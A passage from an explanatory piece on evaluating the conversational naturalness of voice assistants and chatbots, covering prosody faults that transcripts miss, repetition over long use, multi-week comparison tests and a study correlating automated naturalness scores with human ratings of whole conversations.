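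In separate ratings of similar recordings, the systems came close to people on logical coherence and remembering what the other speaker had said. They did worse on rhythm, stress and emotion, and sounded too formal and too eager to agree. Most of these weaknesses don't show in a transcript, so a developer who tests a voice assistant by having raters read its words will miss the main ones.

Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), a post about a benchmark from the voice company Hume, describes further faults that a single clip can't reveal. A system's voice can drift during a conversation until it sounds like a different person, and many systems ignore hesitation. If a bank's assistant asks whether a customer recognises a payment, a firm "yes" and a doubtful "…yes…" call for different responses, but a system that relies on the transcript treats them alike. Hume sells voice evaluations,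 so it has a reason to emphasise what standard tests leave out, but anyone who has used a voice assistant can check these examples.

Repetition takes longer to notice. Suppose a chatbot tells the same joke in a quarter of its conversations. A rater who reads one conversation may find the joke charming, but someone who chats with the bot every day for a month will hear it seven or eight times. Similarly, a chatbot that calls every plan a fantastic choice sounds friendly at first but mechanical by the end of the week.

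Some parts of natural conversation show up only over weeks. A friend who knows about a job interview on Tuesday will ask on Wednesday how it went. A 15-minute game can't test that, and the recordings in the spoken Turing test lasted under about a minute. A developer could have people use A for two weeks and B for two weeks, with half starting with B, and then ask which was more natural to talk to. Each person would provide only one vote, so the test would be expensive. People would also forget a little about the first system, but that is a smaller problem than a test too short for them to notice its habits.

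### Rating whole conversations

Ratings of individual conversations can provide some information that a win rate leaves out. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor*, had at least five people rate each of about 7,000 recorded conversations from 1, "not natural at all", to 5, indistinguishable from human speech. For most recordings, raters judged the conversation as a whole. For many, they also judged the system's side, but they still heard both speakers, because an answer that comes too late or ignores the other person's tone sounds wrong only in context.

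The researchers compared these ratings with scores from two existing programs that predict how natural a single spoken sentence sounds, averaging each program's scores over all the sentences in a conversation. In the main dataset, the averages had correlations of −0.18 and −0.19 with people's ratings of whole conversations, so conversations whose sentences scored higher tended to sound slightly less natural to people. Xu and colleagues think that the programs gave higher scores to formal speech, while people found chatty speech more natural in a conversation. As in the Sesame studies, judging sentences in isolation gave a different result from judging them in context.

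In a smaller set of 490 conversations between people and a system that can listen and speak at the same time, the corresponding correlations with ratings of the system were positive but weak, at 0.09 and 0.15. They rose to 0.24 and 0.31 when the researchers used each conversation's worst sentence instead of the average. One badly garbled sentence may spoil the whole conversation for a listener, and a test that samples one clip per conversation will usually miss that sentence.

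The researchers also trained their own program to predict the ratings. Its predictions for whole conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.48 when it received both speakers' audio separately, and at 0.43 when it received only the system's audio. A correlation of 0.48 means the predictions account for about 23% of the variation in ratings. The program could help a developer find recordings worth checking, but it is not accurate enough to replace listeners.

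Ratings by people also show how close each system comes to sounding like a person, while a win rate shows only which system is ahead. But if the annotators vary as much as those who judged the simulated user messages, a system could gain a point just because its annotators were more lenient. The developer can reduce that problem by having the same people rate both systems in random order and then say which conversation was more natural.
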